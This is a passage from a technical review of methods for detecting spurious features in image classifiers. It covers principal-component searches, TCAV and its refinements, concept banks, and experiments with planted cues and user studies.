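Duplicate units also take places that other cues could have filled. Neuhaus and colleagues found that three of the five units for "badger" had the same five top pictures, so workers effectively judged the same feature three times.

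### Principal components instead of units

Neuhaus and colleagues also inspected a robust network class by class, but they examined directions instead of individual units. They computed each unit's contribution to the class's logit, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these contributions vary most across the class's training images. The directions are at right angles to one another, which makes duplicates less likely.

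Suppose a network has two units and the bias is 0. Half of the hummingbird pictures show a feeder.

| Pictures | Contribution of unit 1 | Contribution of unit 2 | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| without a feeder | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| with a feeder | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| average | 5.5 | 3.5 | 9 |

Unit 1 has the higher average, so the importance score ranks it first, even though it hardly depends on the feeder. The principal component ignores the averages. It points along the difference between the two groups, which is 1 for unit 1 and 3 for unit 2, and it contributes +2 to the logit of a picture with a feeder and −2 to one without. In general, the logit is a constant plus the contributions of all the components:

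logit of class k = constant + α₁ + α₂ + … + α₂₀₄₈

The constant contains the average contributions, so a cue that adds the same amount to every picture of the class is part of the constant and belongs to no component. This blind spot is the reverse of the one in Salient ImageNet.

For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues took the 128 components with the most variance. They altered a plain grey image to maximise each component, and kept the ten components whose images the network assigned to the class with the highest confidence. If a feeder appears on the grey image and the network classifies the image as a hummingbird with high confidence, the feeder alone is probably enough for that classification. An amplified photograph of a hummingbird at a feeder can't show this because the bird is already there.

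A machine learning researcher then marked a component as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the object, the top five training pictures all contained that same thing, and the heatmaps lay mostly off the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. A second person removed doubtful cases, leaving 322 spurious components in 233 classes.

| Class | Cue | Spurious unit for this class in Salient ImageNet |
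|---|---|---|
| hummingbird | bird feeder, red flowers | none |
| freight car | graffiti | none |
| koala | eucalyptus and other plants | none |
| indigo bunting (a bird) | twigs | none |
| mountain bike | forest | none |
| quill | handwriting | none |
| hard disc | label | none |
| fireboat | water jet | yes, the same cue |
| gondola | houses and river | yes |
| flagpole | US flag | yes |
| bookshop | shop front | yes |
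| puck | ice hockey players, edge of the rink | yes |

For every class except the fireboat, "yes" means only that the class has a spurious unit, which may stand for a different cue. Some of these cues reappear in the section on sparse autoencoders.

The survey did not report graffiti on freight cars, although the crowd workers would have known how to judge it. Their instructions gave it as an example of something that is not part of the object. Neuhaus and colleagues also showed that Singla and Feizi's own robust network relies on the graffiti, as it does on the cues for "hummingbird" and "koala". The bird feeder was likewise missing from the top five units, but the same network's top components included it.

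Neuhaus and colleagues examined 100 of their classes more closely, and Salient ImageNet has no spurious unit for 46 of them. This figure overstates the advantage of their component search, since they chose the classes from their own discoveries and examined ten candidates per class instead of five. Salient ImageNet has spurious labels for 357 classes and the component search for only 233, so at least 124 classes have a label only in Salient ImageNet. Much of that difference probably comes from Neuhaus and colleagues' stricter criteria, which exclude cues that help a prediction but can't trigger it alone. When they compared five components with five units on the same network, the components were clearly more varied. For "groom", the components separated the bride, ceiling lights and trees. For "king snake", they included the hands that hold the snake.

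### Photographs with the cue and without the object

To test ordinary networks, Neuhaus and colleagues collected Spurious ImageNet, which has 75 photographs for each of 100 cues. They ranked the nine million photographs in OpenImages, another collection, by the strength of the component. They kept photographs that at least two of four networks assigned to the class and that two people agreed contained the cue but not the object. Three of the four networks were ordinary, so this test, unlike the grey images, doesn't depend on the robust network alone.

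A network's score measures how well its predicted probability for a class separates these photographs from real test pictures of that class. It is the AUC, averaged over the 100 classes. A network that ignored the cues should score 1.

| Network | Training | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 0.850 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k first, then ImageNet | 0.917 |

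ImageNet-21k is a larger collection with many more classes, including some for the cues themselves, such as flags and bird feeders. Training on it penalises a network for confusing a flag with a flagpole. This helps only partly, and a high AUC can be misleading. One large network scored 0.93 for "quill" but still classified more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting as quills, though with less confidence than for real quills. Every photograph without a puck was classified as "puck". The puck is usually tiny or out of sight in the training pictures, so the networks seem to have learned to recognise ice hockey instead.

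A small additional test gives some idea of how common such mistakes are, which the dataset can't show. Neuhaus and colleagues collected ten pictures for each of three cues without consulting any network. Their robust ResNet-50 labelled six of ten bird feeders "hummingbird", eight of ten canal scenes "gondola" and seven of ten US flags "flagpole". Ten pictures per cue give only a rough rate, and the result applies to a robust network, but it shows that the mistakes are not rare exceptions.

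SpuFix, a correction tested on the same pictures, subtracts a spurious component's contribution from the logit whenever that contribution is positive. The mistakes fell to three, four and zero, while accuracy on ImageNet dropped only from 57.4% to 56.8%. This is direct evidence that much of the robust network's reliance on these cues acts through these components.

SpuFix is less effective on ordinary networks. For each component of the robust network, Neuhaus and colleagues looked for the direction in the ordinary network whose activation varied most closely with it across the training pictures. Removing these directions raised the AUC of ConvNeXt-L only from 0.803 to 0.819. The photographs show that ordinary networks make the same mistakes, but the matched directions seem to capture only a small part of what causes them.

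## Experiments with a known cue: testing with concept activation vectors

The searches described so far began with something in the network, such as a unit or a component, and a person then worked out what it represented. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) began with a concept chosen by the investigator, who collects pictures of it and fits a direction to them. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) then checks whether a class score rises along that direction.

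Example pictures define the concept, so it can be almost anything people can recognise. Kim and colleagues tested colours, textures and objects, as well as gender and race, which are hard to find with heatmaps.

### Fitting the direction

1. Collect pictures that show the concept, such as striped objects. They need not come from the network's training data.
2. Collect random pictures for comparison.
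3. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
4. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart.
5. Take the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept pictures. This is the concept activation vector (CAV).

The classifier's accuracy on new pictures indicates whether the layer encodes the concept. Kim and colleagues found that colours were easy to separate in every layer, while objects and people became easier to separate in later layers. They also sorted pictures by similarity to a CAV to see what it had captured. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", pinstripes came first.

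### From a direction to a score

The next step measures how the class logit responds to a small move along the CAV. For a picture x, the sensitivity is

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

Here a is the picture's activations in the chosen layer, and h is the rest of the network, up to the logit of the class. The gradient ∇h(a) gives the rate at which the logit changes with each unit's activation, and v is the CAV, scaled to length 1. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's pictures for which S(x) is above zero.

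Suppose we want to know whether snow affects the "wolf" score, using a layer with two units whose activations are a₁ and a₂. A linear classifier separates snowy pictures from random ones along the boundary 0.8a₁ + 0.6a₂ = 3, so the CAV is (0.8, 0.6). The slopes of the "wolf" score with respect to the activations differ between pictures because the later layers are not linear.

| Wolf picture | Slope for unit 1 | Slope for unit 2 | Sensitivity to snow |
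|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 |
| R | 1 | −1 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 |
| T | −1 | −1 | −0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = −1.4 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.75. A second network with sensitivities of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and −5 would also score 0.75. In that network, a step towards snow barely changes the logit for three pictures and sharply lowers it for the fourth. The score ignores magnitude, so we can't use it to determine which of two cues has the larger effect.

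In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out the related problem that a sensitivity of zero counts the same as a negative one. This matters most in the layer just before the class scores. There the slopes are the weights for the class, which are the same for every picture, so the score can only be 0 or 1. A snow direction scores 0 whether it has no effect on "wolf" or counts strongly against it.

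The score also covers one class at a time, so testing the "wolf" logit would miss the effect of snow if snow only lowers the "husky" logit.

### Repeating the test

Even a random set of pictures produces a CAV, so Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures each time. They kept a concept only if a t-test showed that its average score differed from 0.5. This removed some misleading results, such as a high score for dots in the class "zebra" in one layer of GoogLeNet.

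The test guards against an unlucky choice of random pictures, but it uses the same concept pictures in every run. If they all share some other property, the CAV can include that property every time and still pass the test. With 500 runs, even a score very close to 0.5 can be statistically significant.

Users who run the test only a few times may get contradictory answers. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) note in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that a score might be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They prove that the variance of a CAV falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. The variance of the score may stop falling, however, because sensitivities near zero keep changing sign between runs. In the example, a run with other random pictures might produce the CAV (0.6, 0.8), which would change picture R's sensitivity from 0.2 to −0.2 and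 lower the score from 0.75 to 0.5.

Schnoor and colleagues replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth score. Each picture contributes Φ(αS), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, and α sets its steepness. With α = 1, the two runs in the example score 0.64 and 0.60 instead of 0.75 and 0.5. The second network, which has one large negative sensitivity, scores 0.38. They also question the usual practice of dividing the pictures among many CAVs and averaging the scores, because each CAV is then computed from fewer pictures and is noisier.

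### Captions with known reliability

To test whether TCAV tracks what a network relies on, Kim and colleagues planted a cue by writing a caption in each picture of a zebra, cab or cucumber. They trained four networks, each at a different noise level. At 0%, the caption always named the right class, while at 30%, each picture had a 30% chance of getting a random word instead.

They estimated how much each network relied on the captions by testing it on pictures without them. The more a network relied on captions, the worse it should do on this test. They then fitted two CAVs for each class, one to its pictures and one to its captions with all the other pixels shuffled.

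For cabs, accuracy without captions was high at every noise level, and the TCAV score was higher for the image than for the caption in all four networks. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions increased with the noise level, and so did the TCAV score for the image.

This experiment is the paper's best evidence that TCAV measures reliance, because the researchers could compare its results with a separate estimate. The evidence is still limited, since it comes from four networks, with detailed results for two classes. The estimate is also indirect, because a network that can use either the object or the caption would do well without captions, yet might still be misled by a wrong one. Hernandez and colleagues later tested this more directly by writing random class names on their test pictures.

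Kim and colleagues also asked 50 people on Mechanical Turk to judge the networks trained at 0% and 100% noise from two types of saliency map, a kind of heatmap based on the slope of the class score at each pixel. In each task, a participant saw four pictures with their maps and rated how important the image and the caption were to the network. Participants gave the higher rating to the more important of the two only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

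The result is a good reason to distrust casual readings of saliency maps, but it isn't a fair comparison with TCAV, because nobody tested whether people would interpret TCAV scores correctly.

### Biases in public networks and a medical test

Kim and colleagues then applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two widely used ImageNet classifiers. Some results were unsurprising, such as the importance of red for "fire engine" and stripes for "zebra". Others concerned things that merely accompany the object:

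- "Apron" was sensitive to the concept "female".
- "Ping-pong ball" was sensitive to a particular race.
- "Dumbbell" was more sensitive to arms than to the other concepts they tried. They used only 30 pictures per concept, from an image search.
- "Dogsled" was sensitive to Siberian huskies. Kim and colleagues list this as common sense, but a husky pulls the sled and isn't part of it.

Researchers already suspected at least two of these associations. Stock and Cisse had noticed the link between ping-pong balls and race, and images generated to represent a network's dumbbell class had included an arm. TCAV added a way to measure such associations. Kim and colleagues did not edit photographs to see whether predictions changed, so their evidence covers only the effect of small changes to the network's internal activations.

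The medical test involved a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from level 0 to level 4. For level 4, the scores were high for the signs that doctors look for and low for an unrelated sign. For level 1, the score was also high for a type of aneurysm more typical of level 2, which is consistent with the network often grading level 1 eyes as level 2. The doctor advising the researchers wanted the network to give this type of aneurysm less weight for level 1.

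The aneurysm is a real sign of the disease, so this is more a core feature given the wrong weight than a spurious one. The example shows how TCAV can suggest an explanation for a known error, but the researchers did not test whether correcting the weight would have fixed it.

### When the direction stands for something else

All of these results assume that the CAV represents the concept it is named after. Researchers usually check this by measuring the accuracy of the linear classifier that defines the CAV, but *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) shows that a CAV can detect the concept fairly accurately even if none of the images used to fit it contain the concept.

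They used 148 kinds of object from Broden, the labelled collection behind network dissection, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For "horse", for example, they fitted an ordinary CAV. They then collected pictures without a horse that the classifier had mistaken for horse pictures, and fitted a second CAV to separate these false positives from other pictures without horses. Averaged over all the objects, the ordinary CAVs detected the right concept with 81% accuracy and the false-positive CAVs with 74%, where guessing would give 50%. The average cosine similarity between the two CAVs for an object was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the CAVs for two related objects, a sink and a toilet.

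Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary CAVs depend heavily on features that merely accompany the concept. The experiment doesn't fully establish this, because the first classifier selected the false positives, so the second was bound to resemble it to some extent. A false positive for "horse" could also be a cow in a field, which shares a horse's legs and fur as well as its background.

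Their test with new backgrounds is more convincing. They kept the object in each test picture but replaced the background with a random picture that didn't contain the concept. The accuracy of the ordinary CAVs fell from 82.9% to 55.1%, not far above guessing. Some of the drop may have occurred because the composite pictures look unnatural. But pictures generated to match the CAV for "car" also showed road and vegetation, which faded when the researchers subtracted the false-positive direction.

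This is a problem when looking for spurious features, because the detection method can itself pick up spurious features. If the CAV for "car" partly represents roads, a high score for some class could be due to cars or roads. The directions were still somewhat useful, since moving along the "dog" direction raised the score in about 70% of cases for dog breeds, compared with about 50% for most other classes.

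### Layers, related concepts and position

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) investigated three other ways a TCAV score can mislead. They used ImageNet and Elements, a set of artificial pictures of coloured and textured shapes. They had defined the Elements classes themselves, so they knew which concepts should matter.

A concept's measured effect can depend on which layer is tested. For the class "solid red squares", crosses appeared to raise the score in one layer and lower it in another, although the CAVs in every layer were more than 93% accurate. In an ImageNet ResNet-50, stripes appeared to matter for "tiger" in a late layer but not in earlier ones. Nicolson and colleagues measured such disagreements with a consistency score that is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of the effect and 0 if they split evenly. The score averaged 0.87 across 16 concepts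 and six ImageNet classes. In 14% of cases it was 0.5 or lower, so at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

**Related concepts.** In one version of Elements, triangles were the only red shapes. A network trained on it had to recognise "striped triangles", for which colour was irrelevant. It classified every striped triangle in the test set correctly, so it probably didn't depend on red. TCAV still gave red a high score, because the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" pointed in similar directions. When concepts never occurred together, the CAV for one also encoded the absence of the others, so the CAV for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green".

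If the concept pictures all show stripes on the left, the CAV represents stripes on the left. This can be useful when position is part of what defines a class. For a class defined as striped triangles on the left, the left-hand CAVs had high scores, while the right-hand ones often had no significant effect. But someone who collects pictures without thinking about position can end up with a narrower concept than they intended.

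Nicolson and colleagues then turned to a more realistic case, a ResNet-50 trained to detect melanoma in the ISIC 2019 skin images. They tested medical concepts from another dataset and three possible spurious features: rulers, dark corners and dark borders. The CAVs for the spurious features were 80–90% accurate. The CAVs for the medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate with random comparison images, and 60–75% accurate with comparison images that doctors had labelled as lacking the concept. With this second set, opposites such as regular and irregular blood vessels had unusually similar CAVs, probably because they used the same comparison images. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful scores.

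The results for the spurious features were also unclear. The ruler seemed to favour a diagnosis of melanoma in one layer and count against it in another, and the two CAVs differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point. The evidence for dark corners was weak. So TCAV could not settle whether the network relied on a cue, even when the cue was visible and the researchers suspected it in advance. Pasting rulers onto pictures would have tested this more directly.

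### Pattern-based vectors

One reason for misleading CAVs is that a linear classifier looks for the best way to separate two sets of pictures, which may differ from the change that the concept causes. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose a simpler direction, the pattern-based CAV. For a concept that is either present or absent, it is

v = (average activations with the concept) − (average activations without it)

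Suppose unit 1 responds to both a timestamp and brightness, and unit 2 only to brightness.

| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| dark, no timestamp | 0 | 0 |
| bright, no timestamp | 2 | 2 |
| dark, timestamp | 1 | 0 |
| bright, timestamp | 3 | 2 |

Subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 cancels the brightness and separates the pictures perfectly, so the classifier's direction, before scaling, is (1, −1). The average activations are (2, 1) with a timestamp and (1, 1) without, so the pattern-based direction is (1, 0). Adding a timestamp to a picture changes its activations in this same direction.

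If the class logit is a₁ + 3a₂, adding a timestamp raises it by 1. The pattern-based CAV gives the correct sensitivity, 1 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 1. The classifier's CAV gives 1 × 1 − 3 × 1 = −2, so TCAV would wrongly indicate that the timestamp lowers the logit.

Pahde and colleagues compared pattern-based and classifier-based CAVs with the true direction, obtained from pairs of pictures with and without a planted concept. The pattern-based CAVs were closer to it in every convolutional layer of VGG-16 on all three datasets, although the classifiers were better at detecting the concept. They also ran TCAV on pictures of artificial birds in which a single body part defined each class, so every network had to use that part. Pattern-based CAVs gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks tested, while the classifier-based ones fell short in two. Scores of 0 and 1 are equally far from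 0.5, so this measure doesn't test whether the sign is correct.

They also retrained networks with a penalty on sensitivity along the CAV, to make the networks less dependent on a cue. In one test, they had added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma pictures used to train a ResNet-18.

| ResNet-18 | Accuracy without timestamps | Accuracy with timestamps on every picture |
|---|---|---|
| before correction | 84% | 54% |
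| corrected with a classifier's CAV (support vector machine) | 82% | 59% |
| corrected with a pattern-based CAV | 76% | 73% |

The pattern-based CAV removed much more of the network's dependence on the timestamp, but it also lowered accuracy on clean pictures more. For the naturally occurring band-aids in the same collection, it lowered the accuracy of an EfficientNet-B0, which already depended little on band-aids, by three points both on pictures with band-aids and on pictures without them.

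Pattern-based CAVs don't solve the problem that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found. When the backgrounds changed, the accuracy of pattern-based CAVs fell from 80.4% to 53.5%, slightly lower than for ordinary CAVs. This is because the formula cancels out brightness in the example only when brightness is equally common with and without a timestamp. If most of the timestamped pictures were bright, the difference between the averages would include brightness too. Similarly, a pattern-based CAV for "car" still includes roads, because roads accompany cars.

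Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues had more success with directions fitted to the outline of the object. These directions, with the same weight at every position in the picture, were 72.8% accurate on ordinary pictures and 60.7% accurate on new backgrounds. But fitting them requires outlines, which don't exist for a concept such as blur.

### Separating related concepts

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, deal with related concepts by fitting many CAVs together and pushing them towards right angles. They minimise

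(error of the pattern-based CAVs) + α ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

Each row of C is one CAV, so CCᵀ contains the similarity of every pair. It equals the identity matrix I when each CAV has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0 to the others. A larger α enforces the right angles between CAVs more strictly.

On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with 40 labelled attributes, the CAVs became almost perfectly perpendicular to each other, and on average they detected their concepts about as well as before. Detection got worse for some concepts, most of all for "young". In a network that generates faces, moving along the ordinary CAV for "necktie" also added a moustache and glasses. The orthogonalised CAV added the tie with much less of either.

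To measure the effect on a classifier, they planted a timestamp in 40% of the pictures of blond people and 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to half of the timestamped pictures and a tenth of the rest, so that the two often appeared together. They then removed the timestamp direction from a VGG-16's activations, much as Anders and colleagues did with band-aids. With the ordinary CAV, accuracy improved slightly on pictures with timestamps but fell considerably on clean ones, while the network did well on both with the orthogonalised CAV.

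This works only for related concepts that someone has labelled. Without labels for the box, nothing in the method would separate it from the timestamp. The method also assumes that the network stores concepts as directions at right angles to each other. A beard and a moustache are both facial hair, so their true directions may well overlap.

### Concept banks

Even with better CAVs, TCAV's main limit is that someone must first propose the concept. TCAV covers only the second of the four steps in finding a spurious feature, which is testing whether the classifier relies on it. The next section describes what happens when the tester doesn't know the cue, and later sections cover automatic concept extraction and CAVs fitted to the latents of sparse autoencoders.

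Testing a long list of concepts is one way to relax the limit. In *Discover and Cure*, Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) built a bank of 224 concepts, including colours, textures, landscapes and household objects. They used Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text, to make 200 pictures of each concept, and fitted one CAV per concept.

Instead of counting positive derivatives, their method looks for concepts whose influence varies within a class:

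1. Divide the training pictures of each class into clusters, and combine one cluster from each class into a group.
2. For each group, compute how the weights of the last layer would change if the network trained on that group alone.
3. Measure how far this change points along each CAV for the class most associated with the concept.
4. Rank the concepts by the variance of this measure across groups.

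Suppose the measure for "bed" in the class "cat" is 5 in a group of indoor pictures and 1 in a group of outdoor pictures, so its variance is 4. Suppose also that the measure for a cat's shape is 3 in both groups, so its variance is 0. The bed is then more likely to be the spurious feature. The method then blends pictures of beds into pictures of other classes during training, so that a bed no longer predicts "cat".

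| Dataset and measure | Ordinary training | Discover and Cure | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift (cats and dogs), accuracy on the worst group | 62.1% | 73.5% | 66.0% |
| Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group | 63.7% | 88.7% | 90.6% |
| Skin lesions, AUC | 0.364 | 0.551 | 0.455 |

The skin-lesion test reversed the correlations in the training data, so a network that relied on them could do worse than guessing. On Waterbirds, Wu and colleagues also gave extra weight to the rare combinations of bird and background. That alone raised accuracy on the worst group to 76.2%, so the concept bank accounts for only part of the improvement. Overall across the datasets, choosing the concept pictures at random worked less well than using the ranking, so the ranking contributed too.

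The ranking is harder to read as an explanation. In the skin pictures, known spurious features included rulers, ink and gel bubbles. The bank had no concept for "ruler", and the top three concepts were "dotted", "stripes" and "stained". Wu and colleagues show that "stripes" resembles the marks on a ruler, but they already knew about the rulers. Someone who didn't would have to go back to the pictures to work out what the stripes were.

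They also tested what happens when the right concept is missing from the bank. The top concepts for cats in MetaShift were "wrinkle", "bed" and "curtain". After they removed "bed" and "sofa", these became "fireplace", "bedrooms" and "paisley". Accuracy on the worst group fell by only 0.2 points, so substitute concepts can be good enough for retraining. A person trying to identify the cue would get a useful hint from "bedrooms" but not from "paisley".

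The bank includes "water", "snow", "flag" and "blurriness", so it could have helped find several of the cues described in earlier sections. It has no entry for watermarks, bird feeders, graffiti or band-aids. Adding them would be easy because a program generates the pictures, but someone would first have to think of them. Wu and colleagues also chose which categories to use for each dataset. For Waterbirds, they used only colours, textures and nature, which suits a dataset whose spurious feature is already known to be the landscape.

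A longer list would not help with a cue that appears in every picture of a class. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that if every cat in the training pictures were on a bed, their method could not determine whether the cat or the bed was the spurious feature.

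## Experiments in which the tester does not know the cue

Adebayo and colleagues measured what happens when nobody has thought of the right cue. They planted cues in training images, so that they knew what each network relied on, and compared explanations from these networks with explanations from normal ones.

### Tags, stripes and blur

The experiments used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of growth, knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background, and it appeared with only one class, such as the pre-puberty hands.

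Planting a cue doesn't guarantee that the network relies on it, so they calculated a spurious score:

spurious score = (images that switch to the cue's class when the cue is added) / (images without the cue that the network first assigned to another class)

For example, if we paste the tag onto 200 such hand X-rays and 180 switch to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for a cue, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. These thresholds exclude networks that rely moderately on a cue, as VGG-16 did on the watermark in pictures of safes. The experiment therefore tests the methods on severe cases, which should be the easiest to detect.

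They asked three questions about each method:

- **Known cue.** When the spurious network receives an image with the cue, does the explanation identify the cue?
- **Unknown cue.** When both networks receive images without the cue, do their explanations differ enough to arouse suspicion?
- **False alarm.** When the normal network receives an image with the cue, does the explanation wrongly suggest that it relies on it?

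### Heatmaps and false alarms

The test covered four heatmap methods that start from the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps by structural similarity, which is near 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. They regard 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are the results for hand X-rays, where "others" is the range for the first three methods.

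| Comparison | Tag, others | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, others | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue: spurious network's heatmap and an ideal map of the cue | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Unknown cue: heatmaps of the two networks, no cue in the image | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm: heatmaps of the two networks, cue in the image | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

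The heatmaps located the tag when it was present, but they did not locate the blur. They also highlighted the tag for networks that did not use it. For dogs, the normal network's plain gradient map had a similarity of 0.76 to the ideal map of the tag, slightly higher than the spurious network's 0.71. So a highlighted tag is poor evidence that a network relies on the tag, at least with these methods.

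The unknown-cue result is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps of clean images don't reveal a network's reliance on the tag. But for three of the methods, the similarity between the two networks' heatmaps was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on their scale, so the heatmaps did differ. Two normal networks might differ just as much, and without that comparison we can't tell whether the difference is related to the tag.

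*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) also criticised these measures. Cardozo and colleagues invented a perfect heatmap method, which always highlights what the network uses, and a useless one, which produces noise. The unknown-cue measure was 0.991 for the first and 0.996 for the second, so it hardly distinguished them. This result may depend on the set-up, since Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between two images of random noise.

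Cardozo and colleagues instead proposed testing whether a separate classifier could tell from an explanation if a network relied on a cue. For each of three planted cues, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't, on artificial pictures of simple shapes. They trained the separate classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30. Guessing would be 50% accurate. When the explanations were heatmaps of images without the cue, the classifier was 84–90% accurate on images from the cue's class and 59–69% on images from other classes.

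Explanations of clean images can therefore contain information about a cue. But the classifier had learned from labelled examples of networks with that cue, which someone who doesn't know the cue wouldn't have. Cardozo and colleagues add that people often can't see the differences the classifier uses. Their result weakens the claim that these explanations are uninformative, but not the claim that people would miss the cue.

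### TCAV and concepts nobody tested

TCAV checks whether a class score rises along a concept's direction. The ordinary concepts for hands were the regions a radiologist examines to estimate bone age, such as the wrist and the finger joints. Adebayo and colleagues used a significance test to compare the TCAV scores of spurious and normal networks.

In tests for the cue itself, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. Wu and colleagues' concept bank includes "blurriness", but this result suggests that including a concept may not be enough to detect it.

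In tests of only the ordinary concepts, TCAV scores did not differ significantly between spurious and normal networks for any of the three cues. This is not surprising, because TCAV tests each concept separately. A network can learn to use a tag without changing how its class score varies along the "wrist" direction. The scores may still have differed, but a tester who saw no significant difference would have no reason to look for a tag.

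TCAV did better than the heatmaps on false alarms. Its scores correctly indicated that normal networks did not rely on the cues.

The third kind of explanation ranks training images by their influence on the network's error for a test image. When the test image had the cue, more of the top-ranked training images also had it if the network was spurious. This helps only a tester who happens to choose a test image with the cue. A common way to check such rankings is to measure the share of top-ranked images that belong to the test image's class. This share was higher for spurious networks, so the check would have falsely reassured the tester.

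Adebayo and colleagues also looked briefly at ACE, which cuts images into segments, groups similar segments and uses the groups as concepts for TCAV, so a person doesn't have to propose the concept. The cutting step isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tried, and it was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. Because ACE pools segments from many images, that 25% could still be enough to form a group for the tag, but they did not report whether one formed.

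### The user study

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to assess networks that classified dog breeds. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, in the control condition, only the predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend the network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only one of the two groups knew that there might be spurious cues. The table shows the median ratings.

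| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Spurious network, not told | Spurious network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the informed participants who saw TCAV scores rejected the spurious network. A rating of 3 is neutral, so the uninformed participants did not reject it, whichever explanation they saw.

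Some of the explanations still seemed useful. Uninformed participants who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations gave the spurious network a lower median rating than the normal one, while those who saw only predictions rated the two equally. Participants shown influential training images gave the same median rating in every condition, so the images didn't help them tell the networks apart. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, though, and the informed control group rated the spurious network above the normal one for no obvious reason. Only 51 of the 200 participants described themselves as machine learning researchers or practitioners, so specialists might have done better.

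### Does this apply to methods that search the training images?

The unknown-cue measure applies to Adebayo and colleagues' example of an engineer whose X-rays contain no tag. SpRAy, CRP and Salient ImageNet, which Adebayo and colleagues did not test, normally use the training images or others from the same source. Some of those images must contain the cue, or the network could not have learned it.

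The tag would probably be easy to find with the training images. Someone who looked at the most important units for "pre-puberty", as the crowd workers did for ImageNet classes, would probably see it in set after set of pictures. SpRAy might have more difficulty if every pre-puberty X-ray has a tag, as it did when almost every picture of a boat showed water. Nobody has run this experiment, so these are only expectations.

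The warning about false alarms probably also applies to SpRAy and CRP. Both use layer-wise relevance propagation, which was not among the heatmap methods tested. But the watermark that Anders and colleagues reported in garbage truck images had high relevance and only a small effect, which suggests a similar problem.

The TCAV result also applies to other methods with a fixed list of concepts, including the original network dissection.

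The result for blur generalizes less well, since Dreyer and colleagues found blur in "Windsor tie" through a channel's example images. Participants in the user study saw neither SpRAy's clusters nor example images for each unit, so the study did not measure how people would do with either.

### SpRAy with very few exceptions

Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps, can find the few images in which a cue and a class do not go together. Many methods for correcting a network need these images. The researchers knew the cue in every dataset and could judge which of many clusterings looked right, so the test was not blind. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could have got the same results.

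The experiments used five datasets with two classes each. Four came in two versions of 1,000 images each, split evenly between the classes. In the symmetric version, the cue matched the class in 98% of the images, which left ten exceptions in each class. In the asymmetric version, one class had the cue in half of its images and the other in ten. The fifth dataset, microscope images of ovarian follicles, had a less extreme natural imbalance.

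The last column below shows how many of the images that SpRAy assigned to a rare group belonged there. An entry with two figures means there were two rare groups.

| Dataset | Class | Cue | Correct in the rare groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | brightness of a small square | brightness of the background | 100% and 82% |
| Squares, asymmetric | as above | as above | 100% |
| Smiling, symmetric | smiling or not | opacity of a watermark | 20% and 58% |
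| Smiling, asymmetric | as above | as above | no usable labels |
| Blond, both versions | blond or not | gender | no usable labels |
| Tissue, symmetric | cancerous or healthy | colour cast from the hospital | 73% in one class, none in the other |
| Tissue, asymmetric | as above | as above | 82% |
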